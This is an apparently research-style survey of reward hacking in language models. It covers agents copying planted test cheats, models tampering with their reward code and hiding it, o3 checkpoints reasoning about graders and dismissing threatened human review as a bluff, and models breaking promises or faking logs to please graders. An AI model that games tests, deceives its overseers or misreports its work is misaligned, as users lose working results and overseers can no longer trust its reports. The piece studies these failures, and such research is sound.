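| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single planted cheat had a very large effect, even though gpt-5.6-luna already cheated in 44 percent of cases without one. Much of that starting rate seems to come from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

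Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Not all of Anthropic's models are this resistant, though. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In that study, cheating spread from small open models, which had learned it through RL, to stronger commercial models whose weights did not change.

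Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may signal that cheating is allowed, or it may simply show the agent how to pass a test that it couldn't pass honestly. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, which is evidence that permission matters. But 68 percent is still high for a cheat recorded as punished. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Both the permission and the method therefore seem to influence agents.

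A warning from an honest teammate helped if it came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 percent when the cheat already had an accepted label.

The agents' tendency to cheat lasted only as long as the text that caused it stayed in their context. Vaid gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents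 cheated. If these agents learned anything, it was only through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt.

### What the models had already learned

Most of these experiments used models that had already been through RL, so an earlier reward may have created the tendency to cheat, and the experiment may only have brought it out.

| Experiment | What took the place of the reward | Had the main models already been through RL? |
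| --- | --- | --- |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Written examples of harmless cheats | Yes |
| *Countdown-Code* | About 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, followed by RL that rewarded cheating | Yes |
| Hu, Wright and colleagues | Documents describing Claude as a cheat | No |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Honest answers written under an instruction to cheat | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues | Scores and comments in a conversation | Yes |
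| Vaid | A teammate's cheat in a shared record | Yes |

The document study is the exception, because its first tests came before any RL. The increases were modest, at 4.4 percentage points for the XL model and 3.1 for Haiku, and the tests used a loose definition of cheating. Still, it is the best evidence among these experiments that a model can become more inclined to game a task without any reward in its training.

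In the other cases, the earlier RL matters less for some conclusions than for others. Azarbal and colleagues compared two copies of GPT-4o-mini, trained on the same answers with different prompts. Both copies had the same earlier training, so it can't explain why only one of them cheated more, but it could explain why the model was so ready to cheat when told to. Similarly, when Vaid compared agents running the same model, their weights were identical, so the difference between them must have come from what they were shown. The model's training may still have made it susceptible. Differences in training might also be why Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat.

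These results mean that a model that cheats wasn't necessarily rewarded for cheating during training. They don't show that released models learned to cheat in one of these other ways. In all four pairs of open models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the version with more RL cheated more, which suggests that RL usually contributes to cheating, whether or not it rewards the cheats themselves.

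Of these routes, contaminated fine-tuning data is the most likely to matter in practice, because developers commonly train on answers from other models and filter them with automatic checks. The cheating in *Countdown-Code* required nothing more unusual. The paper also suggests that a cheat may not come from SFT or RL alone, since in the susceptible models neither the contaminated examples nor the reward was enough without the other. A developer could test this for a released model by removing the cheats from its fine-tuning data and rerunning the same RL.

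## Whether a model that never had reinforcement learning can reward-hack

The documents about cheating made models somewhat more inclined to cheat before they had any RL. Whether such a model can reward-hack depends on what the term means. It can game a task, because task gaming is defined by what the model does with the task in its prompt, not by how it was trained. It could also be reward-seeking, since that definition doesn't require RL. It can exploit a misspecified reward only if something in its training scored outputs, and people disagree about what counts as scoring.

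### Six cases

The table applies the three meanings to six models, assuming that none of them has had RL.

| Case | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming | Reward-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pretrained model imitates a human cheat | No | Yes, if the prompt sets a task | Imitation alone is no evidence of it |
| A model fine-tuned on written cheats | No, unless a faulty score selected the examples | Yes | Possible, but needs separate evidence |
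| A model trained on the outputs of one that cheats | Borderline, if a faulty checker selected the outputs | Yes, if it copies the cheats | Possible, but needs separate evidence |
| A model trained on preference pairs (DPO) | Yes, if the preferences favour something the developers did not want | Only if it cheats on a task in the prompt | Training on pairs alone is no evidence of it |
| An unchanged model whose best-scoring answer is selected | Not by the model, though the selection exploits a faulty score | Yes, when an answer cheats on the task | No |
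| An unchanged model told the scoring rule in its prompt | No | Yes, if it follows the rule against the user's intention | Arguably, within that conversation |

A pretrained model's training text may include code by students who hard-coded the answers to pass an assignment's tests. The model may then do the same when prompted for code that passes three tests. One could object that a pretrained model only continues documents and doesn't take on tasks, and that hard-coded answers are a good continuation of a document that looks like a student's shortcut. This makes it a weaker example of task gaming than the same code from a chat assistant, which has learned to treat the prompt as a request.

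The last case is harder to classify. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary and mentions that a program will score it by counting certain keywords. A model that crams in the keywords is acting on a belief about its grader, which fits the literal definition of reward-seeking. But the belief came from the prompt, and a model that simply follows instructions would write the same summary. The model has gamed the task if the user wanted something readable, but not if the user wanted only a high score. Pan and colleagues count their essay experiment as reward hacking although it happened "without any gradient updates", so in their usage reward hacking requires neither RL nor any other training.

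### Whether every kind of training has a reward

The first column of the table assumes that some kinds of training have a reward and others don't. Several papers seem to undermine this by describing other training methods as RL. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the RL method GRPO, treats SFT, DPO and several RL methods as "either direct or simplified RL techniques". It classifies each method by where the answers come from, what scores them and how strongly each answer changes the weights. In this scheme, SFT has no reward function, and every answer has a strength of 1.

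The argument works best when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own answers, keeping only those that a checker accepts. As in the experiment with honest answers, a reward of 1 for the kept answers and 0 for the rest removes the rejected ones from the policy gradient. For a prompt x, this leaves

k · (average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the kept answers),

where k is the share of answers that the checker keeps. The average in brackets is the SFT update on the kept answers, so both methods change the weights in the same direction. If the developer trains on every kept answer, the factor k takes care of itself, because a prompt with twice as many kept answers supplies twice as many training examples.

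Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, call this method "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for training language models after pretraining. Repeating the sampling and filtering throughout training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6 to 52.3 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for PPO, a standard RL method. A developer could truthfully say such a model had only been fine-tuned, even though a checker's scores determined what it learned. If the checker had a loophole, the model could learn to exploit it much as it would in RL.

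The two gradients are equal only while the answers come from the current model. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that training on a fixed set of filtered answers maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. The proof uses the inequality z ≥ 1 + log z, where z is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. At the start, z is 1 and the two sides are equal. Once an answer has become ten times as probable, the left side is 10 and the right side is only 3.3, so the bound is loose. Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* reports that training on filtered answers from the current model worked about as well at first as training on filtered answers from the starting model, but clearly better later on.

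The argument is weaker for SFT on texts that the model didn't write. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite this as RL too. The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the example exactly and 0 otherwise, and the update is then divided by the probability the model gives to that answer. The division cancels out the chance of the model writing the answer:

π(y* | x) · (1 / π(y* | x)) · ∇ log π(y* | x) = ∇ log π(y* | x),

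where y* is the example. In RL, a cheat that the model would write once in a million attempts will probably never appear, so it earns nothing. In SFT, the developer supplies the cheat, and the extra weight of a million makes up for its rarity. The equation is correct, but it hides the difference between a model that finds a loophole and one that copies somebody else's. The paper itself describes the comparison as "solely" a theoretical lens.

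Pretraining can be rewritten the same way, with a reward for matching the actual next token. If this counts as a reward, a model that learns a misspelling, an outdated fact or a racist joke from the web has exploited a misspecified reward. A label this broad wouldn't help anyone find the cause, because they could only discover what the reward favoured by reading the training texts.

A more useful boundary is whether anything compared possible outputs and favoured some of them. A checker that filters answers does this, and so do people who choose between two answers, but someone who writes an example answer usually doesn't. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case in which every positive reward is 1 and the data source is fixed and independent of the model. When every example has the same reward, only the choice of examples can favour a cheat over an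 honest answer.

Training on another model's filtered answers falls between these cases. In *Countdown-Code*, a checker with a loophole accepted cheating answers from a stronger model, so a faulty score influenced what the smaller model learned. But the smaller model hadn't written those answers and hadn't exploited anything at that stage.

### The reward inside preference training

*Direct Preference Optimization* calls DPO "RL-free", but derives it from the exact solution for RL with a penalty, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / b). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

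r(x, y) = b · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + b · log Z(x).

As before, π is the trained model, π₀ is the starting model and b is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The rest of each reward is calculated from the two models' probabilities.

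Suppose b is 0.1, and training raises the probability of an agreeable answer from 10 to 30 percent and lowers the probability of a frank one from 10 to 5 percent. Leaving out the shared term, the agreeable answer has a reward of 0.1 · log 3, or 0.11, and the frank one has a reward of 0.1 · log 0.5, or −0.07. With a gap of 0.18, people are predicted to prefer the agreeable answer about 54 percent of the time. DPO adjusts the model's weights so that these predictions fit the choices people made.

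If those choices favour flattery when the developers wanted accuracy, the preference data has the same effect as a faulty reward model. The resulting flattery reasonably counts as misspecified-reward exploitation, even though no program scored the model's new answers.

However, the formula is too general to show that every unwanted behaviour comes from a faulty reward. If someone added random noise to a model's weights and put the probabilities from before and after into the formula, it would produce a reward for which the noisy model is the exact solution, even though that reward played no part in changing the model. A reward calculated from the finished model is always higher for whatever that model does more often than the starting one, so it can't be evidence that a reward caused the behaviour.

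In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. As the models moved further from their starting point, the quality of their summaries, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, as also happens in RL against a reward model. With a weak penalty on this movement, some models were at their best after only a quarter of the training data. Correcting for DPO's known tendency to produce longer answers did not prevent the decline.

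Rafailov and colleagues call reward hacking "not well-defined" for these methods, because there is no separate reward model to exploit. They attribute the decline to how little the training data constrains the model. Many policies can fit the same comparisons, and training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones that nobody compared.

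The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still applies the term "reward hacking" to models trained with DPO that settle on a narrow range of safe but unhelpful answers, "effectively hacking the objective". That description fits if people's choices favoured such answers, but not if the model settled on them only because the comparisons didn't rule them out, since there was then no faulty preference to exploit.

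### Picking the best of fifty

A faulty score can make cheating common without any training at all. Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly 49 percent of the time, gets it wrong 49 percent of the time and cheats 2 percent of the time. The grader scores cheats highest, correct answers next and wrong answers lowest. A company samples n answers and gives the user the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. The user gets a cheat whenever the sample contains at least one, so the probability is

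1 − 0.98ⁿ.

For n = 50, this is about 64 percent.

| Answers sampled | User gets a cheat | User gets a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 49% |
| 5 | 10% | 88% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% |
| 50 | 64% | 36% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% |

Sampling five answers helps a great deal, because the grader can usually find a correct one. With more samples, the average score keeps rising while the share of correct answers falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines inference-time reward hacking by this pattern, in which stronger selection past some threshold keeps raising the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

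The result depends on how highly the grader scores the cheats compared with the best honest answers. If one honest answer in twenty scored higher than every cheat, the best of 50 would be a cheat only about 5 percent of the time, and the best of 200 almost never would. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through changes to weights, selection among outputs and revisions to prompts. Similarly, in a small worked example there, the location of a scoring error changes which behaviour each method favours.

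In this example, the selection process exploits the grader's fault. The model cheats in 2 percent of its answers whether or not anyone selects among them, and it has never been trained on the grader's scores. The cheating answers are still task gaming if the model knew about the tests and wrote code to get around them. But the grader could instead overrate something innocent, such as long answers. The company would then give users too many long answers even though the model hadn't gamed anything.

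If the company removed the grader, users of this model would again get cheats 2 percent of the time. A model that had learned to cheat through RL would keep cheating, because the habit would be in its weights. Cheating can also get into this model's weights if the company fine-tunes it on the selected answers. About 64 percent of the training examples would then be cheats, so the scoring fault would affect what the model learns as well as which answers users get.

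### The X-ray classifier

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 survey, Rogero argues that RL "is not necessary for reward hacking", which can occur whenever one measure stands in for another. The survey's example is a study of image classifiers, not language models.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on labelled chest X-rays. In one experiment, the images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 percent showed signs of pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2 percent did. A network could therefore do well by recognising which hospital an image came from.

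The network's score is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new images from the same two hospitals, the network scored 0.931. Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network scored only 0.815. Within each of the original hospitals, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH ones.

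Zech and colleagues then built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent but varying how it was divided between them. These are the results when the rates were equal and when the difference was greatest in each direction:

| Pneumonia rate in the training set | Score on the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
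| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the disease, the networks scored better in familiar hospitals and worse elsewhere. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a clue, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. Rogero's summary, that the models identified scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, goes slightly further than the evidence. A separate network, trained to identify hospitals, did so almost perfectly. Zech and colleagues inferred from the experiment with different pneumonia rates that the pneumonia networks also relied on the hospital.

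The objection is that this is ordinary shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the same X-ray study as an example. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. They mention reward hacking only as something that happens in RL and related methods when the reward function contains a shortcut. On their account, reward hacking is one kind of shortcut learning, whereas Rogero's usage would make the X-ray shortcut an example of reward hacking.

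When a coding model hard-codes the expected outputs, its answer is already bad on the training task, and the grader should reject it. The X-ray network, by contrast, can label an image correctly because it recognises the hospital. The label is correct, and so is the training signal that favours it, but the rule behind the label doesn't work elsewhere. A better grader would catch the hard-coding, but a grader that checks only the diagnosis would still accept the X-ray label.

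The X-ray network also had no instructions to violate, so it wasn't gaming a task, and nothing suggests that it represented a grader. It counts as reward hacking only under a definition as broad as Rogero's. The survey uses that definition consistently, so the claim about RL is correct under it, but the X-ray study adds little to what is known about cheating by language models. The fine-tuning and document experiments are better evidence that a model can game tasks without RL. RL could still make cheating much more common, as the DeepSeek comparison suggests.

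### What to repair

The classification matters because the cases need different fixes. In the best-of-50 example, the company doesn't need to retrain the model. It could sample five answers instead of 50, correct the grader, or change how it selects answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a more pessimistic selection rule that leaves the reward model unchanged. A model that games a scoring rule stated in its prompt may only need a prompt that describes what the user wants.

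The X-ray network needed different training data. Equalising the two hospitals' pneumonia rates in that data raised its score in Indiana, with no change to the training method. Likewise, a language model that learned to cheat from written examples needs those examples removed from its training data. Closing loopholes in an RL environment would not help, because the model never trained in one.

When a checker or a set of preferences selected the unwanted behaviour, developers have to correct how answers are selected as well as the data. If they delete the cheats from one batch of filtered answers but keep the same checker, it will let more through in the next batch. With DPO, they may need new comparisons, or a stronger penalty for departing from the reference model if the model has started giving kinds of answers that the comparisons didn't cover.

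Sometimes developers have no faulty score to fix and no cheating examples to remove from the data. In one case, training on honest answers made a model think about the tests more often. In such cases, developers have to change the model's dispositions, for example by training it to admit that it can't solve a problem. This may also be the only option for a company that adapts someone else's model and can't inspect its earlier training.

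A behaviour can also need more than one repair, as when OpenAI both removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data.

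## Tests of whether trained models pursue reward itself

It is harder to choose a fix for cheating without knowing why a model cheats. If it hard-codes test outputs out of habit, penalising that may be enough. But a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader might respond to the same penalty by behaving well only when it expects to be checked. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a model would tamper with its own reward. In 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants.

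### Why behaviour and written reasoning leave the motive open

A model that pursues high scores behaves just like one that does what its developers intended when the grader rewards what they intended, and even a model that cheats may do so only out of habit. Some models mention reward in their written reasoning, but Turner argues that this evidence is still ambiguous. He gives four readings of a model writing that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, as a student might talk about getting full marks. It may be repeating a pattern from its pretraining data, in which AIs often reason about reward. It may want the reward as a means to some other goal. Or it may value reward for its own sake, which is the only reading that would count against his 2022 forecast.

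One transcript can fit all four readings, but the readings predict different behaviour when circumstances change. A model that uses "reward" to mean good work should keep doing good work after it learns that the grader prefers something worse. A model that only repeats a familiar phrase should act the same without it. A model that pursues reward as a means to another goal should stop once reward no longer serves that goal, whereas a model that values reward for itself should continue. Researchers therefore have to vary these conditions and see whether the behaviour changes.

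### An early test of reward tampering

One approach is to give a model access to the code that sets its reward. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues first trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the earliest environments, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The researchers then let the model see and edit a version of its own training code, including its reward function. They never trained it in this last environment.

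The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so the difference isn't due to chance. Training the model not to be sycophantic made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it, and training it to be harmless made no significant difference.

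The experiment showed that a model can progress from flattery to reward tampering without being rewarded for tampering, but it is weaker evidence about the model's motive. The researchers had rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and given it a private scratchpad for planning, so a general readiness to cheat could explain all 45 cases. Turner counts the result in his favour because the model almost always left its reward alone when it could have raised it. However, a model can also seek reward without touching any code, by writing whatever it expects the grader to like, and the experiment didn't test for that.

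### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. For example, a model filling in a fictional company's safety logs might reason about whether a program will scan its answer for certain keywords.

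One study examined part of the RL that made o3 more capable, before the model had any safety training. Over this period, the share of alignment-test transcripts in which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. None of the training environments concerned alignment. The model never made such remarks in tests of its abilities, but it reasoned more about grading and oversight in general in both kinds of test.

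Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, since in a test called Log Falsification the model metagamed more often while writing about as much as before. Incentives seem to matter more. In another test, the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. Awareness of the evaluation rose during training in this version, but not in the version where scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment.

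Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in o3's training environments during this period, so rewards for cheating probably didn't cause most of the increase. Thinking about what a grader checks can also help a model earn reward honestly, for instance by helping it notice a requirement it had missed. Training then reinforces this thinking along with the honest answer. Reward-seeking could therefore grow even where graders are sound, though the OpenAI post did not test that explanation.

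A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking. In one test, the model had to show a safety board its answers to a survey about seeking power, and it could falsify them. It reasoned about a growing range of things the environment might reward, but the rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started. Its reasoning was also so convoluted that the researchers often couldn't tell why it acted as it did.

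Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of transcripts at the end of this RL to 2.7 percent in the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned better motives or learned not to write such thoughts down, and OpenAI had not yet found a way to tell which. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, it appeared in about 0.03 percent of the assistant's turns.

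### A hint about reward that contradicts the request

Elaborate scenarios can lead a model to reason about whether they are real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* avoids this by using a task with almost no story. The model is told to give a number of one kind, such as an even number, but a hint about the grading favours an odd one. The researchers counted how often three versions of the model followed the hint: an early and a late checkpoint (saved versions) from o3's capabilities training, and the released o3. The late checkpoint followed it most often.

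The researchers renamed the field containing the hint to check whether the model followed it simply because it stood out. As training went on, the model followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" more and more often, but it didn't follow one labelled "cost" or "loss", which are quantities that are normally minimised, so it was responding to the label's meaning. By the end of training, it could even interpret and follow a hint written in an extremely obscure programming language.

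The model may instead have taken the hint as a clue to what the user really wanted. The researchers tried to rule this out by telling it that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, even when told that almost every answer would be checked against the user's instructions. When warned that a person would read its reasoning after any violation, it sometimes decided that this was a bluff and that "there is no actual human review".

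These results are hard to explain as the model misunderstanding the request, but they don't show that it believed everything in the prompt. The researchers caution that they measured which interpretation the model leaned towards, and that it often considered nearly all of them.

A model can also game a test for reward-seeking. In one transcript in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a model must choose between the preferences of users and graders. It appears loyal to users, but it chooses their preference because it expects graders to reward that answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 likewise treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

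### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by changing a model's beliefs before testing it. They fine-tuned the model on invented articles, memos and textbooks, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They measured reward-seeking by how much the model's behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader changed.

They started with choices of coding style that have no right answer: whether to build a Python list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or a longer for-loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors gracefully or let a program stop at once. The documents attributed preferences about these choices to four authorities: an OpenAI grader used in RL, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The documents never showed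 an AI obeying these preferences, because the model might then simply have copied that AI.

Teaching a model about one authority at a time didn't work. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model that wanted to help users might learn that graders reward comprehensions and conclude that users like them too.

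The researchers therefore taught two copies of the same model that the grader and users want different things. One copy learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learned the reverse. If the model writes comprehensions 80 percent of the time regardless of what either wants, both copies will do so and the gap between them will be zero. If it follows the grader, the first copy might write comprehensions 95 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, a gap of +75 points. If it follows users, those figures will be reversed and the gap will be −75 points.

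For most comparisons, the paper reports the gap in log-odds:

gap = logit R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − logit R(grader wants not-f, other wants f),

where f is a feature such as list comprehensions, R is the share of answers that contain it, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). This scale allows for the fact that a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. A rise from 50 to 59 percent multiplies the odds by 1.4, whereas a rise from 90 to 99 percent, also nine points, multiplies them by 11. Since the logit is infinite at exactly 0 or 100 percent, the researchers added one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it to each count.

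To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured authority in all three. For example, when the grader and users had conflicting preferences about comprehensions, the grader-pleasing model showed a gap of 81 points towards the grader. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model's gap leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way and the extra training hadn't fully overcome this.

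These three models learned their loyalties from fairly few examples, so their preferences may be shallower than those a long RL run would produce. The check shows that the method can distinguish between authorities, but it doesn't show that the method would detect every kind of reward-seeking.

### How the gap changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of authorities on every choice of style, in both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

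This means the model didn't just become more obedient to any authority in the documents. The researchers also considered whether it had become better at recalling the documents. If the model had always leaned slightly towards graders, remembering their preferences more often would widen only the gaps that involved a grader. The researchers found that neither better recall nor the other explanations they examined, including longer reasoning, adequately accounted for the increase.

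The most striking results came from a test of honesty. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task. The tool requires administrator rights, which the model can get only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing the task by any means. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

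| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats breaking a commitment as a failure even if the agent finishes the task. It then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?", concluded that the tests would fail, and broke its promise.

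The late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often before it read the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, possibly because all of them discussed honesty, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger difference than the early one in Log Falsification, where the model had to choose whether to fake a regulatory report.

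### Models trained to cheat

The method also gives some evidence about what a model learns from cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used RL on coding tasks to train versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that edited the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured how far these versions and the original models followed the grader's supposed preference for comprehensions or loops. The figures are averages over the grader's conflicts with users, leadership and EU law.

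| Model | Shift towards the grader, original | Shift towards the grader, trained to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why the model changed how it writes lists to suit the grader. Neither would a general tendency to cheat, because using a list comprehension doesn't bypass any requirement. The training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b, at least, to do what it believes graders reward. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward more readily than Kimi K2.5 did.

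However, the original models had none of the additional RL, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of more RL. A third version, trained for as long on the same tasks but with protected test files, would help separate the two. The absolute figures for Kimi K2.5 are also hard to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

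### Limits and criticism

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how far the released o3 seeks reward. But the 33-point shift in the original gpt-oss-120b suggests that some of the tendency can remain in a released model. All the o3 evidence comes from one training run, and most of it from short coding tasks. The trend was clear on the short Python tasks and the promise-breaking test, but weaker and less certain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

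Each reported rate comes from a single fine-tune. To estimate how much results vary between fine-tunes, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method. The final rates ranged from 82 to 86 percent. Any two of these runs shared more than 80 percent of their documents, so runs on independent sets of documents would probably vary more. Variation of that size couldn't explain a 78-point difference, but it matters more for the smaller gaps.

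The researchers also adjusted the documents and training settings extensively before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, it might not be a reward-seeker, or it might have failed to recall the documents at the right moment. More capable models may also realise that the documents are false and hide how they would otherwise behave.

One critic on LessWrong pointed out that it is strange to set the grader against a leadership with a strict policy on quotation marks, and suggested that good safety training might make models favour their developers. Implausible documents could bias the gap at any single checkpoint, but they explain the increase less well, because all the checkpoints were given the same documents. In the honesty test, the leadership had a more believable preference, and the gap was large.

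The same critic objected that the published transcripts were cherry-picked. The paper says they were, but it also gives overall figures for a set of tests aimed at reward-seeking. In those tests, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at one in 39 to 42 percent, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about a grader. The critic also noted that the study tested only the models' behaviour and didn't examine their internals.

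### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic has searched its own models' internal activity for thoughts about graders. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early training snapshots that wrote about graders although nothing in the task mentioned one. One snapshot, asked to add a post to a business's social media schedule, listed what "the grader probably checks". Another received a publication date that had already passed and guessed that the grader's clock might be set differently, instead of asking the user about the mistake. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such written reasoning in the final model.

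Anthropic looked for thoughts that the model didn't write down, using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a sample of a model's internal activity into a short text description. Anthropic sampled 50 points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes and had another model judge the descriptions. In about 5 percent of episodes, the descriptions mentioned grading although neither the prompt nor the model's text did. In 0.5 percent of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader, though some of those prompts did mention grading. The descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic called the method preliminary and the rates imprecise.

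Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports experiments that go further by intervening in the model's activity. These used a different version of the model, so the results may not hold for the released one. In coding environments where Anthropic thought the model was most likely to exploit a grader, both the autoencoder and a monitor that read the model's written reasoning showed awareness of grading rising during training. Probes, which measure how closely a model's activity matches a chosen pattern, also detected more signs of this awareness in these environments than in others.

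The researchers then suppressed the activity associated with being graded while the model worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. The reward for its behaviour also fell. The researchers had expected the graders to favour these habits, so this result is good evidence that thoughts about grading helped cause them. The suppression mainly changed how the model presented its work rather than how it solved the problem, and it didn't seriously increase misconduct.

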